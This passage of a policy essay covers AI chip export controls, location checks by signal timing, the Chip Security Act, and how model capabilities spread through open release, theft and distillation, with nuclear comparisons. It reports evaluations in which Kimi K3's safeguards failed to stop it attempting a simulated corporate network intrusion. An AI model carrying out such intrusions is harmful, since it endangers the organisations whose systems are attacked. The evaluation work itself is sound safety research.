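| Timing a chip's replies | That the chip is close to a trusted server | Does not cover chips in transit or storage |
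| Checking the buyer's ownership before sale | Links to a restricted company | Nothing about what happens afterwards |
| Auditing a cloud company | How much computing power each customer gets | Requires access to commercial records |

Avellar and Grunewald rate visits, return requests and timing as the most effective ways to establish location. They rate checks on shipping documents as weak because smugglers can forge the documents. Visits are not foolproof. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read the labels and also confirm that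 the equipment runs.

One of these proposals uses timing to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A smuggler could leave a device in Singapore to forward the messages to a chip in China, but the extra distance would delay the reply.

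Networks are never perfectly regular, so the server has to allow some slack for honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the distance a smuggler could hide within that slack:

d = c × (T − T_min) / 2

Here c is the speed of the signal in fibre, T is the longest reply time the server accepts, and T_min is the fastest reply time from an honest chip. Each millisecond between T_min and T lets a chip be about 100 kilometres farther away without detection. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a check with a gap of less than 26 milliseconds could in principle distinguish the two locations.

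Their own design reduces the slack by building a 5G radio into the chip's package and putting a private 5G base station at each approved site. In simulation, the slack fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the check rejected every attempt to forward answers from 300 kilometres away. The design is still far from a working system, because they have not built the hardware and they simulated a base station with no other traffic. The design may also be more precise than necessary for distinguishing Singapore from China. Avellar and Grunewald favour a simpler version that relies on security features already in the chips.

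A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow or missing reply could mean that the chip is in China, on a poor connection or switched off. The check would still give investigators a list of specific chips to ask about and the name of the company that sold them, both of which they lacked in the California cases. If owners had to respond every month, a missing shipment could attract attention within weeks.

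Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia that passes every check may still be used by a customer in Beijing, a situation the November 2026 rule is meant to address. To do that, regulators would need to know who a cloud company's customers are and how much computing power each of them gets.

### Objections, and the Chip Security Act

The usual objection is cost, which differs widely between methods. Sending inspectors to data centres around the world would strain an agency whose total budget was $191 million in 2025, although the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors. Timing checks are much cheaper per chip once the software exists.

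Chip makers have questioned whether tracking technology can be ready soon. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the requirement, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster and the association's members have opposing interests in whether tracking is considered feasible.

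Privacy is a weaker objection to some designs than to others. CNAS proposes software that lets an owner prove only that a chip is outside China, which reveals much less than a continuous record of its position. Video inspections expose the inside of a customer's building. The Texas design goes furthest, since a chip could compute only while it held a short-term permit and would have to pass further checks to renew it. A hospital or bank in a friendly country might reasonably object to equipment that a regulator or a network fault could disable.

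The objection on trade is that foreign customers may prefer a supplier that does not track its products, and each lost sale would help a competitor, most likely a Chinese one. The protests against the AI Diffusion Rule show that allied governments resent American conditions on their purchases. The objection has limited force for now because buyers of the most powerful chips have few alternatives, but a tracking requirement would give them another reason to look for some.

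The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would make some form of checking compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). By November it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

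On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that this was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Both chambers still have to vote on the final text.

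The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and would let the department choose among several kinds, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, since Iran prepared for inspectors in this way when it cleared the Kalaye workshop.

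The bill as drafted also lets companies simply attest to where their chips are, according to Newsroom America. If the department accepted attestation alone, the requirement would amount to another end-user statement, signed after delivery instead of before.

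## AI models: copying by release, theft and distillation

Chip controls apply to the hardware that companies use to train and run AI models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The model's abilities can therefore spread without any hardware crossing a border. A developer can publish the weights, somebody can steal them, or another developer can train a new model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation.

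| Route | Who decides | What the recipient still needs | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The developer, unless a government requires a licence | Chips to run the model, owned or rented, and some technical skill | Not after others have downloaded the file |
| Theft | The thief, if the developer's security fails | The same | Only if investigators find every copy |
| Distillation | The developer of the new model, as long as it can get answers from the old one | Its own model to train, chips and engineers | The original developer can cut off access but cannot take back its answers |

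### Open release

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes their growing use worldwide, including in the United States. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

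The developer decides whether to release a model and on what terms. Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but a licence deters only users who worry about a lawsuit. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company also published software for running the model and for operating AI agents at scale. The software reduces the skill a recipient needs.

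Open models still trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that these results come from 70 tests of narrow skills, and that the gap was a little longer for extended attacks on simulated networks.

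The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American equivalent of AISI, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subject areas and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models. If either estimate continues to hold, anyone will be able to download a model with the new abilities of the best closed models less than a year after those abilities first appear.

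UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together shortly before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

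### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make the next model less useful to hackers. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

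Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released version and 33.3 per cent for the older K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A likely reason is that finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and correcting programs.

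DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been clearly better at this than V4.1-Flash, so Moonshot did hold something back. But a hacker who wanted a slightly stronger model could download DeepSeek's. British officials had raised the same objection to blocking inverter exports to Pakistan. People who download K3.1 Pro can also try to train the missing skills back into it, though they would have to find suitable training material.

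### Theft

A thief who copies a closed model needs the same chips and skills to use it as somebody who downloads an open one. Theft may spread the model less widely, because a government or criminal group that has stolen an advanced model has reasons to keep it to itself. The developer may not know that a copy exists.

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for protecting model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company yet met the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a capable government would take the fourth or fifth. This assessment is more than two years old, and although it is evidence of how exposed the companies were, it doesn't measure how often anyone stole from them.

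*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that companies cannot realistically keep their secrets from the most capable governments. Trying could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. The paper instead recommends protecting models against terrorist groups and employees who might leak them on principle, partly by giving each employee access only to what the job requires.

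Khan's access to secret papers at FDO supports this concern about insiders. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or not, that they have planted weaknesses in their weights, so that a thief could not trust a stolen copy. The CIA did something similar when it sold the Khan network defective equipment, but it kept the defects secret.

### Distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to send. CNAS (2026) notes that the technique has many legitimate uses. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools to do this. CNAS also lists unauthorised distillation, industrial espionage and acquiring more computing power among the ways Chinese companies try to catch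 up.

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques such as distillation with misappropriation. The two are hard to tell apart because the technique is the same whether or not the original developer has agreed to it. The developer sees only a customer asking many questions, as plenty of honest customers do.

Distillation usually copies less than theft, because the new model can learn only from the answers its developer collects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weak at hacking. This is plausible but unproven. The public versions of American models have safeguards meant to refuse hacking requests, which would leave a copier with few good answers to train on. If distillation did cause the weakness, Moonshot overcame it quickly, because three months later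 K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks on the company's own test.

### Export rules for models

Governments have done much more to control chips than models. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have extended controls to model weights. Policymakers have paid even less attention to model outputs, which are all someone needs to copy a model by distillation.

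China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another AsiaOne article, reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft also does not cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, so it would do little to prevent distillation.

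The exemption makes sense for files that anyone can already download, because requiring a licence would not retrieve them. It also means that officials can realistically act only before the first release. The rules' effect on a model such as K3.1 Pro would depend on what the company must do under the simplified procedure and whether officials ever refuse permission.

### What researchers make of the nuclear comparison

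Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear history for lessons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so, on subjects from the early atomic age to power station safety rules. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it provides ideas about deterrence and arms control, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can help identify policies that worked for nuclear technology but will fail for AI.

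*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed comparison. It likens training a model to enriching uranium, an AI chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In both cases a government can monitor a scarce and expensive physical input. But the paper finds "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". Information about weapon designs has often not been enough to build a weapon, whereas published weights let a user with moderate skill avoid the enormous cost of training.

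*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a nonproliferation programme for AI with three parts. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their model weights and research, and the companies' services would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. The programme is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states, while the strategy relies on deterrence to manage rivalry between the great powers. The paper argues that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower.

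Refusing dangerous requests works only while the developer runs the model itself. If a company elsewhere publishes a similarly capable model, users refused by one service can download that model instead. The proposal therefore needs agreement among all the countries with leading developers, including China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms. China's draft controls on malware technology are some evidence for this, although its treatment of open-source releases suggests otherwise.

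Other authors prefer different comparisons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likens AI to cryptography, which also runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses. Governments found cryptography hard to regulate through export controls. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that AI development resembles the atomic bomb only in its most centralised form. AI models spread more gradually, and far more people are involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the nuclear rules took decades to build and still have large gaps.

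Few of these writers mention the Khan network. Hatz's review does not discuss it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) names it, but as a historical example of the limits of inspections. Sastry's group refers only in passing to the illegal networks that helped North Korea. This is surprising because the Khan network is one of the best nuclear examples of private individuals copying sensitive files and passing them to customers.

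### Model weights and centrifuge drawings

Libya had the network's centrifuge drawings and manuals in an easily copied electronic form, but it lacked the parts, gas and experienced engineers to build a working plant. Someone who has a model's weights is much closer to being able to use it. Khan's drawings explained how to build a machine that would then have to enrich uranium for months, whereas weights are comparable to the enriched uranium itself, because the developer has already done the expensive training. A government that wants twice as much enriched uranium has to do twice as much work, but anyone with a file of weights can copy it almost for free. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with published models, which spread cheaply.

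The recipient of a large model still needs equipment to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in working memory. A user therefore needs a server with many AI chips, but can rent one, which Libya could not have done with a centrifuge plant. This requirement may put the model out of reach of a lone amateur, though not of a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. Smaller open models need much less equipment.

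Someone who gets a model running still has to do more to cause harm with it. For hacking, little more is needed, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself on ordinary computers. K3's one success in ten attempts shows that this was already possible in July against a weakly defended network, if somebody gave the model a way in.

Building a physical weapon takes materials and equipment as well as knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* argues that AI may lower the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, which is knowledge gained through practical experience. An AI model might have answered some of the questions that Iranian officials took to the network in the 1990s, but it could not have supplied the rotors or gas that Libya lacked. Controls on materials and equipment would therefore still matter even if everyone had the same AI model.

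Copied weights also resemble Khan's drawings in that they do not give the recipient the experience or computing power to develop the next model. A stolen or downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones, whereas Iran was still using a 1970s centrifuge design three decades later. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about competitors, but less so for a hospital or water company with old software, because a model that can break into that software today can still do so next year if nobody has fixed the flaw.

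### Restricting access, openness and defence

The main argument for keeping the most dangerous models closed is that release is permanent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the weights. The tests of K3 support this concern, since its safeguards allowed hacking even before release.

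How much a restriction achieves depends on what other developers do. The measured lag suggests that keeping one model closed may delay the spread of its hacking abilities by only a few months. Companies that sell closed models also have a commercial interest in restrictions. The website Lawfare reports a claim by a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. The safety argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence about the particular model they want to restrict.

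Supporters of openness say it lets outsiders test models, helps smaller companies compete, and spares countries from depending on a few suppliers. The letter Microsoft published calls for rules based on demonstrated harms and rejects the assumption that closed systems are safer. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The wide use of open models is good evidence that people find them valuable, but it does not show whether defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

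The K3 assessment gives some support to the argument about outside testing. The two governments examined the model while Moonshot was still running it, so they did not need the published weights. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests, and they could have run the others with the weights.

Other writers put more weight on preparing for models that will spread anyway. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may delay the spread of an ability more than prevent it, and that society should use the time to prepare. Jenkins, the former British ambassador to the IAEA, sees nuclear controls in much the same way, but those controls could gain years. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between closed and open models leaves defenders less time. Özcan, Petropoulos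 and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, would combine such preparation with technical safeguards and new standards for open models.

The best policy may therefore differ between models. Holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download, as DeepSeek's was when Moonshot made its cuts. Delaying release is more useful for the first open model with a dangerous new skill, if software companies use the time to fix the vulnerabilities it could exploit. Tests before release are needed to tell which case applies, and someone must have the power to act on the results. The British and American governments published their findings on K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released, but neither had authority over Moonshot.

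In that case defenders had some advantage, because the best American models were well ahead of K3. A company with access to one of them could already look for the flaws that K3 might find. That helps only organisations with enough staff to fix the flaws before the open models catch up.
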